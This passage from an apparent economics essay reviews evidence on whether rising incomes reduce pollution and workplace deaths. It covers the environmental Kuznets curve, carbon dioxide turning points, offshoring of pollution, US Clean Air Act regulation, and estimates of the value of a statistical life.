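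Emissions and concentrations also behave differently. Grossman and Krueger used concentrations, mostly in cities. As countries develop, factories and people first crowd into a few cities and later spread out, so city air can improve while the country as a whole emits more. Stern cites Selden and Song (1994), who estimated the turning point for national emissions at about $10,400 for sulphur dioxide and about $13,400 for nitrogen oxides. In his 2015 paper, Stern still estimated a turning point near average income for concentrations of fine particles. In the version published in 2017, he concluded that growth reduces even these concentrations only at very high incomes.

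Further research has not settled the question. Bettarelli, Furceri and colleagues (2025), in *Economic development, carbon emissions and climate policies*, report that surveys cover about 200 articles, about 80 per cent of which find an inverted U. This count is not decisive, because about 40 per cent of the articles look at a single country, and the simulation with unrelated series suggests that the shape can easily appear by chance. Leal and Marques (2022), in *The evolution of the environmental Kuznets curve hypothesis assessment*, also reviewed more than 200 articles and found that the results are sensitive to the formula researchers choose. The pattern is patchy even within one country. *Is the Environmental Kuznets Curve Still Relevant in the Modern Context?* (2025) compares 151 Chinese cities and finds that only three of its pollution measures are significantly related to any of the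 social and economic variables, each to just one.

### Carbon dioxide

Nemat Shafik, whose research lay behind the World Bank's 1992 report on development and the environment, found that city air pollutants peaked at incomes between $3,000 and $4,000, but carbon dioxide and municipal waste per person kept rising with income. According to Stern, the carbon result has mostly held up. *Economic growth and environmental quality*, a meta-analysis of 588 estimates, also found no support for an inverted U in greenhouse gases.

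Several recent studies do find a peak. Bettarelli and colleagues used data on 191 countries from 1989 to 2022 and found that carbon dioxide per person starts to fall at an income of about $25,000 in 2015 dollars. *Economic Development and the Environment* (2026) puts the turning point higher, at about $43,700. *A Dynamic Nonlinear Panel Decomposition Model for the Global Environmental Kuznets Curve* (Amoroso, García-Martos and Koopman, 2026) finds a peak for 15 large economies that make up about three quarters of the world economy.

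Amoroso and colleagues also account for drifting series, which many earlier studies ignored, by letting each country's emissions drift for reasons unrelated to income. They build the curve from two S-shaped parts, one for growth, which raises emissions, and one for a green transition, which lowers them. But if the transition starts at a higher income than the growth does, this formula always has a peak. A good fit is therefore weaker evidence for the inverted U than if the formula allowed other shapes.

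The new results make it hard to claim that carbon dioxide emissions can never follow the curve, but at best they start to fall much later than smoke does. The income-effect account can explain the delay. The people who pay for a filter on a local chimney, or their neighbours, breathe the cleaner air, while most of the benefit of cutting carbon dioxide goes to people in other countries.

Suppose that preventing a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $50 and saves the world $100 of harm. A country that suffered all of that harm would act at once, but one that suffers 5 per cent of it saves itself only $5, so its citizens would lose by paying for the reduction alone. If costs stay the same, they would have to value the avoided harm ten times as highly to break even. At an income elasticity of 0.6, the figure from the surveys about nature, that would require their incomes to grow about 46-fold.

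Much of the harm will also fall on people who have not been born. They cannot buy a cleaner product, refuse a job or vote, so they have none of the usual means of influencing producers. Their protection depends on how much living people care about them.

Policy can still bring the peak down. Bettarelli and colleagues found that the curve is lower and flatter in countries that price carbon, especially through a tax. This fits an objection by Castle and Hendry (2026), cited by Amoroso and colleagues, that emissions come from burning fossil fuels and not from growth as such. A country that replaces its coal can cut emissions at any income. But Bettarelli and colleagues gave each country a single average policy score for the whole period, so their main comparison cannot fully separate the effect of a high carbon tax from that of other advantages the country may have, such as plenty of rivers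 for hydropower.

### Whether rich countries sent their pollution abroad

If rich countries got cleaner by closing their steelworks and importing steel, their people's demand for clean air only moved the pollution elsewhere, and the world as a whole gained little. Today's poor countries could not all do the same, because the last of them would have nowhere to send its dirty industry.

The evidence suggests that moving production abroad usually explains only a small part of the clean-up. In *Is green growth possible?*, an article for the International Growth Centre, Alexianu cites Levinson's 2009 finding that it accounts for only about 10 per cent of the clean-up of American manufacturing. Stern, reviewing research on rich countries, likewise finds that it played a weak role, if any. Alexianu adds that some other studies have found a larger role.

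People who argue the opposite often cite the pollution embodied in imports, meaning the pollution that foreign factories gave off in making them. This figure can overstate how much importing reduced a rich country's own emissions. Suppose a rich country imports steel whose production abroad gave off 3 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and its own cleaner steelworks would have given off 1 tonne making the same steel. The imports embody 3 tonnes, but importing the steel reduced the country's own emissions by only 1 tonne. Stern makes this objection, and notes that a rich country can be a net importer of emissions simply because poorer countries use dirtier methods to make the same things.

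Trade remains a bigger worry for carbon dioxide than for smoke, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted. Moving a smoky factory abroad removes the smoke from the people who complained about it, but it doesn't reduce the harm from carbon dioxide, and if the new factory is dirtier, everyone is worse off. Bettarelli and colleagues count only what each country emits on its own territory, so part of the fall they find at high incomes could come from production moving abroad.

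### Whose losses count

Grossman and Krueger suspected that citizens' demands had led to the cleaner air, and in 1996 they wrote that growth could not replace "vigilance and advocacy". Torras and Boyce asked why richer countries should have more of both. Richer people may want clean air more, or they may have more power to get it.

Their starting point is the usual rule of cost-benefit analysis. Write bᵢ for the net benefit of a polluting activity to person i, which is negative for someone who loses more than they gain. A government that follows the rule sets pollution so as to maximize the sum of everyone's bᵢ. Boyce had earlier proposed that real governments behave as if they maximize a different sum,

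π₁b₁ + π₂b₂ + π₃b₃ + …,

where πᵢ is the power of person i. The two rules agree if everyone has equal power.

A hypothetical factory affects three people. Its owner gains $90 a day, a customer gains $10 from cheaper goods, and a neighbour loses $130 from the smoke. The owner has three times as much power as either of the others.

| Person | Net benefit | Power | Net benefit × power |
|---|---|---|---|
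| Owner | +90 | 3 | +270 |
| Customer | +10 | 1 | +10 |
| Neighbour | −130 | 1 | −130 |
| Total | −30 | | +150 |

The factory does $30 more harm than good each day, but it runs because the total weighted by power is positive. If everyone had equal power, it would have to close. It keeps running as long as the owner has more than about 1.33 times the power of each of the others.

Rising income could stop the factory in two ways. The neighbour might mind the smoke more, but with the weights in the table and the others' gains unchanged, the harm to her would have to exceed $280 a day, more than double what it is now. Or she might learn to read the pollution reports, join a party and vote, and the factory could then close even if she minded the smoke no more than before. Stokey's model has a single human weight, B, while Boyce's rule gives each person a separate weight.

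The rule predicts too much pollution only if the people who gain from it tend to be more powerful than the people who lose, and too little if the losers have more power. Torras and Boyce expect the gainers to be more powerful because richer people own more of the factories and buy more of the goods. Richer people don't like dirty air any better than others do, but they can escape some of it by buying a house in a clean suburb or taking holidays in the country, so they have less reason to press for a law. Torras and Boyce also take up a suggestion by Simon Kuznets, after whom the curve is named, that the same income inequality makes power more unequal in a poor country than in a rich one.

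Because power can't be measured directly, they used three stand-ins for it: income inequality, adult literacy, and a score from 0 to 12 for political rights and civil liberties. They added these to an equation like Grossman and Krueger's and applied it to sulphur dioxide, smoke and heavy particles in the air, oxygen and faecal bacteria in rivers, and the shares of people with safe water and sanitation. They estimated the stand-ins' effects separately for countries with incomes above and below $5,000 per person.

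Among the poorer countries, those with more rights tended to have better readings on all five measures of air and river pollution. One extra point on the rights scale was associated with about 5 micrograms less sulphur dioxide per cubic metre of air, compared with an average of 33. Higher literacy was linked to less sulphur dioxide, fewer heavy particles, more oxygen in rivers and better sanitation. In the richer countries, the effects of rights were weaker, and more rights were even linked to less oxygen in rivers.

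Once these measures were included, income usually mattered less, and it no longer had a statistically significant effect on smoke or heavy particles. As Torras and Boyce acknowledge, this does not rule out a growing demand for clean air, because income still mattered for some of the other indicators. But it suggests that part of the apparent effect of income came from having citizens who could read and complain.

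Income inequality fitted the theory less well. Among poorer countries, more unequal ones had more sulphur dioxide and smoke, and fewer people with safe water, as the theory predicts. But they also had fewer heavy particles in the air and more oxygen in their rivers. Torras and Boyce put little trust in any of these results because the income data were poor. They doubted, for example, the figures showing Peru as more equal than Costa Rica.

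The larger weakness is that they compared different countries instead of following the same ones as literacy, rights and inequality changed. Each country had only one figure for each of these, so the 1,188 readings of sulphur dioxide contain far less independent evidence about rights than their number suggests. Countries with few rights may also have had more coal, older factories or cities in worse locations. The usual remedy is to compare each place only with itself over time, but this is impossible when the figure for rights never changes. The pollution readings also come from 1977 to 1991, while the scores for rights come from 1995, so a country that held its first free election in 1990 counts as free throughout the 1980s.

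Harbaugh and colleagues could test this better because they had a democracy score for every year. Comparing each measuring station with itself over time, they found that one more point on a ten-point scale went with about 3 micrograms less sulphur dioxide per cubic metre, against an average of 49. This result held under most of the changes that overturned the income curve, and it agrees with Barrett and Graddy's results on political freedom. But a country that becomes democratic usually changes in other ways at the same time, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

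However, Joshi and Beck (2018), cited by Bettarelli and colleagues, found that political freedom worsened the environmental damage from economic activity, possibly because industries were freer to lobby against regulation. In the three-person example, this would happen if new freedoms increased the owner's power more than the neighbour's.

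## Factory air pollution in the United States

Comparisons between countries could not establish why pollution fell, because rich countries differ from poor ones in too many ways. Shapiro and Walker (2015), in *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?*, studied American factories, whose emissions of the most common air pollutants fell by 60 per cent between 1990 and 2008 although they produced a good deal more. To find the cause, they matched Census Bureau surveys of what individual plants made and spent with EPA records of what those plants emitted.

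They began by writing total pollution Z as

Z = X(κ₁e₁ + κ₂e₂ + κ₃e₃ + …),

where X is total factory output, each κ is one product's share of that output, and each e is the pollution from a dollar's worth of that product. Changes in X, κ and e are the scale, composition and technique effects. Shapiro and Walker kept every e at its 1990 value and let X and the κs follow their real course. Emissions of nitrogen oxides, gases from burning fuel that help to form smog, would then have risen by 20 to 30 per cent. They actually fell by almost 50 per cent, so cleaner techniques account for the whole fall and more.

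Earlier researchers had reached a similar result with figures for whole industries, but such figures can hide changes in what each industry makes. If steelmakers switch from a dirty kind of steel to a clean kind, the industry will seem to have improved its methods even if it hasn't. Shapiro and Walker divided manufacturing into 1,440 products, including 24 from blast furnaces and steel mills, and got nearly the same result.

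### The implicit pollution tax

Factories may emit less per product because the law requires it, because efficient plants waste less fuel, or because foreign competition closes the dirtiest plants. To separate these causes, Shapiro and Walker built a model in which firms pay a tax on each tonne of pollution and can lower their tax by polluting less. The United States regulates factory pollution through hundreds of overlapping rules instead of such a tax, so they used the model to calculate the single tax that would have made firms behave as they did.

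A firm in the model has labour l with productivity φ, and it uses a share ξ of that labour for cleaning. Its output q and pollution z are

q = (1 − ξ)φl and z = (1 − ξ)^(1/α)φl.

This is Stokey's formula again, with 1 − ξ in place of x and 1/α in place of β. Shapiro and Walker estimated α from counties that came under stricter federal rules in the early 1990s, where plants had to spend more on cleaning. Their estimate of about 0.011 makes β about 90, so giving up 1 per cent of output removes about 60 per cent of the pollution. Cleaning therefore takes far less output than in the earlier example with β = 3, although pollution in Stokey's model still falls with income only if σ is above 1.

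In this model α is also the share of its costs that a firm would pay in pollution tax, so a firm's costs and emissions are enough to calculate the tax per tonne. A firm with costs of $100 million would pay $1.1 million. If it emits 1,100 tonnes, the implicit tax is $1,000 a tonne. If its emissions later fall to 550 tonnes while its costs stay the same, the tax must have risen to $2,000 a tonne. Shapiro and Walker did a fuller version of this calculation for 17 sectors, allowing for changes in wages and the number of firms. The implicit tax on nitrogen oxides roughly doubled between 1990 and 2008, and the taxes on other regulated pollutants rose by at least as much.

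They then recalculated the period several times, each time letting one cause change as it actually did and holding the others at their 1990 levels. If only foreign competition had changed, nitrogen oxide emissions in 2008 would have been about 5 per cent lower than in 1990. If only American firms' productivity and export costs had changed, emissions would have been almost the same as in 1990. Changes in what people bought would have raised emissions by roughly 20 per cent after 2000. Regulation alone would have produced most of the actual fall.

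Productivity had only a small effect on pollution. More productive plants emit less per unit of output, but other plants can use the workers and fuel this saves to make more goods, which creates more smoke.

The method treats almost any fall in emissions relative to costs as a higher tax, a weakness that matters for the income-effect account. Suppose the law requires factories to fit the best filter on the market, and an engineer invents one that lets through half as much smoke for the same price. Emissions halve and the implicit tax doubles, even though the law is the same.

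Two checks by Shapiro and Walker suggest that the implicit tax does follow regulation. After a programme of tradable permits for nitrogen oxides began in the eastern states in 2003, the implicit tax on the industries it covered there rose by about 230 per cent relative to what the model would otherwise predict, with no similar rise beforehand. The implicit tax on carbon dioxide, which was almost unregulated, fell by about 4 per cent over the 18 years.

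### Cleaner air without stricter rules

Brock and Taylor (2010), in *The Green Solow model*, show that pollution can rise and then fall even if policy never becomes stricter. They start from Robert Solow's model of growth, in which a poor economy grows fast while it builds up machinery, then slows down as each extra machine adds less. In their version, society always spends the same share of output on cleaning, and engineers make that spending more effective at a steady rate. In the long run,

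growth of emissions = growth of output − rate of progress in cleaning.

If emissions per unit of output fall by 4 per cent a year, total emissions rise while the economy grows by 7 per cent a year, peak when growth slows to 4 per cent, and fall once growth drops below that. This can happen without any increase in people's demand for clean air, and it fits the steady background decline that Stern found.

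Brock and Taylor's evidence goes back further than Shapiro and Walker's. Emissions per dollar of American GDP were already falling in 1948, when their data begin, and they kept falling at a roughly constant rate for each pollutant. Total emissions of sulphur dioxide and carbon monoxide did not peak until about 25 years later. If the federal rules of the early 1970s had started the clean-up, emissions per dollar should have been flat before those rules and dropped sharply afterwards.

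US sulphur dioxide emissions fell from about 32 million tons in 1973 to 17 million in 2001, yet spending on pollution control rose quickly as a share of GDP only until 1975, then barely changed for the next 20 years. Controls on the main air pollutants cost about half of one per cent of GDP. In 15 European countries, sulphur emissions per unit of GDP fell by almost 10 per cent a year from 1980, while pollution control of all kinds cost an average of 1.3 per cent of national income. In models like Stokey's, by contrast, people have to spend a growing share of output on pollution control.

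Brock and Taylor do not conclude that policy was irrelevant. Someone must make factories spend even a constant share on cleaning. New York, St Louis, Pittsburgh and Los Angeles had tried to control pollution before 1970, which may explain part of the early decline. Strict rules can also give engineers a reason to improve filters, in which case the steady progress is partly a result of policy.

### Which account fits better

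The flat spending on pollution control is weaker evidence against regulation than it looks. Under Shapiro and Walker's formula, factories could cut emissions by 60 per cent while producing a third more if they moved about 1.3 per cent of their effort from production into cleaning. Rules could therefore become much stricter without a large rise in costs. But 1.3 per cent is more than the total factories said they spent on pollution control, about half a per cent of sales. Either the surveys missed much of the cost, or each dollar spent on cleaning came to remove more pollution, as Brock and Taylor suppose.

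Carbon dioxide emissions are a better test of whether fuel-saving inventions made the air cleaner. Burning fuel produces both carbon dioxide and smoke, so these inventions would have reduced both. But factories emitted about as much carbon dioxide in 2008 as in 1990, so greater efficiency cannot be the main reason the other pollutants fell. Better filters could be the main reason, since they remove soot but not carbon dioxide, though a factory has little reason to fit one unless somebody requires it.

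Brock and Taylor tested their model on carbon dioxide emissions in 173 countries from 1960 to 1998, partly because almost nobody was trying to reduce them. As the model predicts, emissions per person grew more slowly in countries where they were already high. But total American emissions continued to rise until the 2008 recession. Technical progress without regulation slowed the rise in carbon dioxide emissions but did not reverse it.

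*Looking Back at 50 Years of the Clean Air Act* (Aldy, Auffhammer and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies of federal air rules and found that differences in strictness between places affected emissions. The evidence that regulation reduced emissions is strong after 1990 but much weaker for the decades before 1970, when emissions per dollar were falling even though there were few federal rules.

### Whether richer voters wanted the rules

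If regulation cleaned the air, the income-effect account holds only if rising incomes brought about the regulation. Californians can put a proposed law on the ballot by collecting signatures, so their votes on these proposals show directly what they want. Kahn and Matsusaka (1995), in *Demand for Environmental Goods*, studied all 16 environmental proposals of this kind between 1970 and 1994. Fourteen would have increased environmental protection, and industry groups sponsored the other two to head off stricter measures.

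For each proposal, Kahn and Matsusaka compared the vote in 57 counties with income per person. They also controlled for the share of residents with a degree and for the proposal's possible cost to local people, which they estimated from the county's income from farming, forestry, construction and manufacturing. Around the average income, support rose with county income for 13 of the 14 protective measures, and the effect was statistically significant for 10.

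At the highest incomes, the effect usually reversed. The estimates were negative for 12 of the 14 measures, and significantly negative for six. Five of those six involved parks, coasts or other public spaces. Kahn and Matsusaka suggest that rich people see less need to pay for public land because they can buy a holiday home or visit a private campground. This reasoning applies less well to city air, which is harder to escape.

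The proposal most relevant to factory smoke came in June 1972. It would have let the state close businesses that broke air standards, removed lead from petrol and banned several pesticides. Support was about 2 percentage points higher for each extra $1,000 of income per person, in 1983 dollars, though this estimate is imprecise. But only 35 per cent of voters said yes, and the measure failed in every county, including the richest. Some voters may have objected to its breadth, since the main environmental groups thought it went too far and stayed neutral. Of the 16 proposals, 6 became law.

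Income and education were so closely linked across counties that Kahn and Matsusaka could not cleanly separate their effects. They think less-educated workers opposed the measures because their jobs were more at risk. If so, better-off people seem to want clean air more partly because the job losses would fall on others. County averages can also hide how individuals voted.

*Essays in Environmental Economics* (Waterfield, 2015) used more detailed data, taking results from small neighbourhoods for California's votes between 2006 and 2012. Support for environmental regulation rose modestly with income. Measures that needed taxes or borrowing had more support in poor and rich neighbourhoods than in middle-income ones, which is almost the opposite of Kahn and Matsusaka's curve. The result for regulation is more relevant to clean air laws, and it suggests that higher incomes help such laws pass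 but do not determine whether they do.

### What house buyers paid for cleaner air

House prices are another sign of how much people value clean air, but they are hard to interpret because a smoky city may have expensive houses if it also has good jobs. Chay and Greenstone (2005), in *Does air quality matter?*, addressed this problem using the Clean Air Act, which imposed strict rules on polluters in "nonattainment" counties, where airborne dust exceeded a federal limit. A county just over the limit should otherwise resemble one just under it, so a later difference in house prices probably reflects the difference in air.

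Dust fell substantially in the nonattainment counties, and house prices rose. A 10 per cent reduction in dust raised house values by about 2 to 3.5 per cent. The cleaner air added about $45 billion to the value of housing in those counties between 1970 and 1980.

This is good evidence that people would pay for cleaner air, but the higher prices came after the law. The result is also an average value, and does not show that the value rises with income.

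There is some doubt about which counties the early rules affected. Chay and Greenstone classed counties by their own dust readings, but until 1978 the EPA designated whole regions, so about two thirds of American counties were officially in nonattainment in 1972. In *The Impact of the Clean Air Act on Particulate Matter*, Cropper, Muller and colleagues (2023) found that using the official designations made little difference to the estimated fall in dust. By those designations, dust fell by 9 to 10 micrograms per cubic metre more in nonattainment counties than elsewhere during the 1970s.

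In *Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy*, Cropper, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared counties within the same state and, unlike Chay and Greenstone, found no significant effect of the official designations between 1969 and 1976. They found an effect of 6 to 7 micrograms only after 1978, when the EPA began to designate single counties and Congress had made the rules for new factories stricter. They think regulators at first concentrated on the dirtiest counties in each region. That would explain why dust fell in the counties Chay and Greenstone picked out, but it would also make those counties less like a fair experiment.

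House buyers may also undervalue clean air. Sullivan (2016) points out in *The True Cost of Air Pollution* that estimates of the value of clean air based on house prices, including Chay and Greenstone's, are only a fraction of the cost of the deaths that pollution causes. One possible reason is that buyers do not know how dirty the air is or how it harms them. If so, better information could raise demand for clean air even if incomes stayed the same.

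### Why the law came in 1970

Income rose gradually, but Congress passed the Clean Air Act in a single year, so rising income can't explain the timing alone. Americans had also seen that polluted air could kill. In October 1948, smoke from metalworks settled over Donora, Pennsylvania, and about 20 people died within days. London's smog of December 1952 killed thousands. By the late 1960s, researchers were also linking ordinary city pollution to illness and death, which suggested that it endangered people who had never lived through such a disaster.

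Campaigners turned this concern into political pressure. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, and the Senate passed its version of the Act unanimously that September.

Britain's experience suggests that a disaster can bring a law forward. Parliament passed a Clean Air Act in 1956, less than four years after the London smog, when British income per person was only about half what America's would be in 1970. After Donora, the United States took 22 years to pass a strong federal law. American incomes rose by about two thirds in that time, so the income effect may explain why the country was readier to act. But new health findings and a new mass movement also emerged, and it is impossible to tell from a single law how much each contributed.

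### Whether high income protects the rules

Since 1970 the Clean Air Act has required the EPA to set air standards that protect public health with a margin of safety, so voters have not had to win each new limit separately. In 2001 the Supreme Court confirmed that the agency may not consider cost when it sets these standards. In 2024 the EPA lowered the annual limit for fine particles, which are small enough to lodge deep in the lungs, from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9.

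The next administration moved to loosen pollution limits. In July 2025 President Trump gave some chemical plants and other factories two more years to meet limits on hazardous air pollutants. In November the EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down the new limit for fine particles, which would bring back the old one. In February 2026 the agency revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for its limits on carbon dioxide from vehicles.

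Americans had not become poorer, so a fall in income cannot explain the change. High income may still explain why the change was limited. The Act remained law, and a return to 12 micrograms would undo the latest tightening but would not bring back 1970 levels of pollution. But voters choose a president for many reasons, and someone willing to pay for cleaner air may still vote for a candidate who weakens the rules.

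Hollingsworth, Jaworski and colleagues (2022), in *Economic Geography and the Efficiency of Environmental Regulation*, estimate that the national air standards are worth $40 billion a year to Americans, with most of the gain in a few cities. People elsewhere therefore have less reason to defend the standards.

Some critics think the rules had gone too far. The Cato Institute's *Rethinking Air Quality Regulation* argues that the link between fine particles and death is uncertain, and that the EPA should weigh costs openly when it sets a standard. Weighing costs is compatible with the income-effect account, since people who want cleaner air also want other things. The result depends on how much weight the comparison gives to what people want.

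In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses that a rule would prevent by reducing fine particles and ozone, saying the estimates were too uncertain. It said it would still consider these health effects, but its official comparisons of costs and benefits now include the dollar cost of a factory's filter without a dollar value for the lives the filter saves.

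## Safety at work in the United States

The dollar value of a life, which the EPA has stopped applying to fine particles and ozone, is based largely on the wages of people in dangerous jobs. Workers can also use wages to express a demand for safety directly to an employer, as the roofers did when they held out for more money and got a guard rail.

Viscusi and Aldy (2003), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, explain how a labour market can put a price on danger. Safety costs employers money, so at a given profit an employer can pay higher wages if it leaves the work dangerous. Workers want extra pay for danger, so the riskier of two jobs that need the same skills must pay more. Economists call the difference a compensating wage.

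Suppose a worker has a chance p of being hurt or killed in a year. Write U(w) for his well-being at wage w if he stays unharmed, V(w) if he does not, and U′ and V′ for what one more dollar would add in each case. The extra pay he needs for a little more risk is

dw/dp = [U(w) − V(w)] ÷ [(1 − p)U′(w) + pV′(w)].

The extra pay a worker asks for to accept a risk depends on what he stands to lose, divided by what an extra dollar is worth to him. A richer worker usually asks for more, because he has more to lose and an extra dollar is worth less to him.

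The value of a statistical life is the amount people pay or accept for small changes in their risk of death, expressed per death avoided. If two jobs differ only in danger, and the riskier one kills one more worker in 5,000 each year and pays $1,000 a year more, dividing $1,000 by 1/5,000 gives $5 million. Together, 5,000 workers in the riskier job receive that much extra each year, and on average one more of them dies, though none of them agreed to die for $5 million. If their employer could prevent that death for $3 million a year, it would save $2 million a year because it would no longer have to pay the extra wages. For an employer who cares only about profit, avoiding those wages is the reason to protect workers' lives.

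### Wages and deaths from 1940 to 1980

In *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, Costa and Kahn (2003) measured how this price changed as American jobs became much safer. They took the wages of full-time male workers aged 18 to 45 from five censuses, ten years apart, and matched them to official death rates for 110 industries. They left out farming, transport, telecommunications and utilities, mostly because the death rates were missing or erratic.

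Between 1940 and 1980, deaths at work fell by about 0.08 per million hours worked, or roughly 17 a year for every 100,000 full-time workers. About 90 per cent of the fall came before 1960. Costa and Kahn found that between 82 and 100 per cent of the improvement happened within industries, rather than through people moving between them, for example from mines to offices. Construction and manufacturing contributed most of it. American factory smoke also fell mainly because industries changed how they did the same kind of work.

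For each census, Costa and Kahn estimated how much more a man earned per hour if his industry had one more death per million hours worked, after allowing for his age, race, education, state and a few other characteristics. In 1980, young men with a high-school education earned an extra $5.35 per hour, in 1990 dollars. Over a million hours, that comes to $5.35 million in extra pay for one additional death, up from about $1 million in 1940. A different form of the equation gives a rise from $1 million to $4.3 million.

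Workers wanted more extra pay per unit of danger even as their jobs became safer, which is a sign that demand for safety was growing. If safety had only become cheaper to provide, employers would have offered more of it, and workers who already had fairly safe jobs would have asked for less extra pay per unit of the remaining danger. A law that forced employers to fit machine guards would also have lowered that extra pay.

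This is better evidence for the income-effect account than anything in the pollution record, because it includes a price. But it shows only that demand for safety grew, not that demand caused most of the fall in deaths, and the timing doesn't fit that explanation well. By 1960, when most of the fall was over, the value of a statistical life had only about doubled. It more than doubled again by 1980, while deaths fell little further. Perhaps the cheap improvements had all been made by 1960, and higher pay could no longer buy much more safety. Or something besides workers' demand may have caused much of the earlier fall.

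Costa and Kahn compared the price with gross national product per person and got an income elasticity of 1.5 to 1.7. That estimate rests on five points in time, and the 1960 figure is too imprecise to rule out a premium of zero. Without 1980, when a change in how firms reported accidents may have distorted the data, the elasticity is 1.3 to 1.6.

Some biases make the estimates too low, and others make them too high. Men who mind danger least take the dangerous jobs, so their pay understates what other people would want. Abler men can get jobs that are both safer and better paid, which lowers the estimated premium if the census does not record their ability. In the other direction, jobs that kill more people also injure more, and some of the extra pay is for injuries. When Costa and Kahn allowed for injuries in their estimate for 1980, the premium for deaths shrank by about a quarter. The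 death rates also came mainly from large firms, which were probably safer than small ones, and understating the danger makes the premium per unit of risk look larger.

The elasticity depends on how these biases changed. Costa and Kahn think these changes hid part of the increase, partly because benefits had become a larger share of pay by 1980 and partly because injured workers received more generous compensation, which reduced the compensation workers needed in their wages.

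The prospect of a longer and better retirement also made life more valuable because, as Costa and Kahn point out, it gave a young man more to lose. The chance of dying within a year at age 65 fell from 3 per cent in 1940 to 2 per cent in 1980. Some of that improvement came from medical discoveries that would have helped people at any income, so an elasticity calculated as if income caused the whole rise in the value of life will be too high.

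### Whether dangerous work pays more

Some critics doubt that compensating wages exist outside a few special jobs. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank focused on workers' interests, objects that the theory assumes full employment. When there is unemployment, a worker who refuses a dangerous job may have no other job to go to, and the employer can hire someone else at the same wage.

The statistician Andrew Gelman takes the critics' side in *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), relying on the economist Peter Dorman. In the discussion below the post, Dorman accepts that there may be a wage premium for fishing off Alaska, where the danger is obvious and good deckhands are scarce. But he objects that economists treat data merely consistent with such a premium as proof that it exists everywhere, when its size probably varies a great deal from job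 to job.

The older studies are open to this criticism because industries differ in many ways besides danger. Lee and Taylor (2017), in *Randomized Safety Inspections and Risk Exposure on the Job*, used a better test, based on government inspections of randomly chosen workplaces. If an inspection makes a plant safer and its wages then fall behind those of plants that weren't inspected, its workers had been paid extra for the danger. Lee and Taylor found such a premium and put the value of a statistical life at $8 to $10 million in 2016 dollars. Dorman would still want case studies that follow individual plants from an inspection to a lower wage, which is reasonable, but the evidence from random inspections makes it hard to argue that the premium doesn't exist.

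A wage premium for dangerous work does not always make the work safer. One of Gelman's readers quotes the journal of William Brewer, who visited the mercury mines at New Idria, California, in the 1860s. Once a year, men went into the brick chambers where the mercury vapour condensed to clean them out. They earned $20 a day, and three or four days of this work ruined many of them for life. The mine had no trouble finding more men. Its owners paid the higher wages instead of removing the danger, presumably because that cost less than changing the furnaces.

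Workers also cannot demand higher pay for a danger they overlook. Another reader cites a January 2026 news report about workshops that cut artificial stone for kitchen counters, where the dust destroys workers' lungs over many years. Safety officials visited more than a hundred of these workshops in six months and saw no worker wearing adequate breathing protection during the most dangerous tasks, though a respirator costs perhaps $100. The wage studies mostly leave out slow diseases like this one because they count deaths from accidents.

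### Income elasticities above and below 1

Most other estimates of the income elasticity are lower than Costa and Kahn's. Viscusi and Aldy pooled studies from countries with different income levels and estimated it at 0.5 to 0.6. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) estimated it at 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 in other countries.

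Like the surveys about nature, these studies mostly compare richer people with poorer ones instead of following a population as it gets richer. Taiwan's economy grew so fast that researchers can compare the two approaches there. Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2022), in *Is Survival a Luxury Good?*, found that between 1982 and 1997 the value of a statistical life in Taiwan rose about fivefold, while household earnings rose by 60 per cent and the risk of death at work fell by almost half. By Costa and Kahn's method, these figures imply that the elasticity of the value of a statistical life with respect to household earnings was between 2 and 5.

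Hammitt and colleagues think that is far too high. The usual method takes the average slope of the curve relating wages to risk in each year, but a worker's own trade-off depends on which job along that curve he chose, and Taiwanese workers were moving to safer jobs as they got richer. So Hammitt and colleagues used each worker's age, education, household income and other details to predict how risky a job he would choose, and worked out his trade-off at that level of risk. When they compared these trade-offs across workers with different household incomes, the elasticity dropped to between 0.65 and 0.91. They add that Costa and Kahn's figure has the same weakness as the usual method.

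Old industries had other reasons to raise wages. If young Taiwanese left steelworks for electronics because electronics offered better careers, the steelworks had to pay more to keep their staff, and the increase looks like extra pay for dangerous work. The correction also mixes differences between households with changes over the years, so it does not isolate what happens when the same people grow richer.

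The largest recent collection of evidence points to an elasticity of about 1. In a 2025 report, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, pooled 3,870 estimates from 276 studies in 49 countries. Its chapter *Potential VSL adjustment factors* gives elasticities of 1.0 to 1.1 in most versions of the analysis. Using only changes over time within countries raised the estimate to about 1.6, but the confidence interval, from −1.5 to 4.8, is so wide that this estimate is nearly useless. *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* advises governments to use 1, and to check their results with 0.5 in rich countries and 1.5 in poorer ones.

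American figures since 1980 suggest a lower elasticity. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, joined Costa and Kahn's series for the value of a statistical life to the $13.7 million that the US Department of Transportation used for 2024. After inflation, the value grew by only 0.4 per cent a year from 1980 to 2024, while income per person grew by a little under 2 per cent a year, which implies an elasticity of about a quarter.

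But the early and late figures in that series come from different methods, and the change of method could account for much of the slowdown. The recent growth wasn't measured either, because the U.S. Department of Transportation has raised its 2012 figure of $9.1 million each year in line with prices and incomes. Its *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* assumes that the value rises in proportion to income (an elasticity of 1), whereas in 2008 the department assumed an elasticity of 0.55.

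Hammitt and colleagues explain that in the standard model the elasticity should be larger than the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is σ in Stokey's model. Estimates of that coefficient start at around 1, and many are above 5, so the theory implies a high elasticity. The elasticity can be smaller than the coefficient if people can change how many hours they work, so a measured elasticity below 1 doesn't refute the theory. But it fits poorly with the σ of 1.5 that Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose for existential risk.

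The disagreement matters because danger in Stokey's model falls with growth only if the elasticity is above 1. Suppose the value of a statistical life is $1 million and a machine guard costs $1.2 million for each death it prevents, so employers leave it off. If incomes double, the value of a statistical life rises to about $1.5 million with an elasticity of 0.55, $2 million with an elasticity of 1, and $3 million with an elasticity of 1.6. Employers fit the guard in all three cases if it still costs $1.2 million. If its cost has doubled along with incomes, as the model assumes, they fit it only when the elasticity is 1.6.

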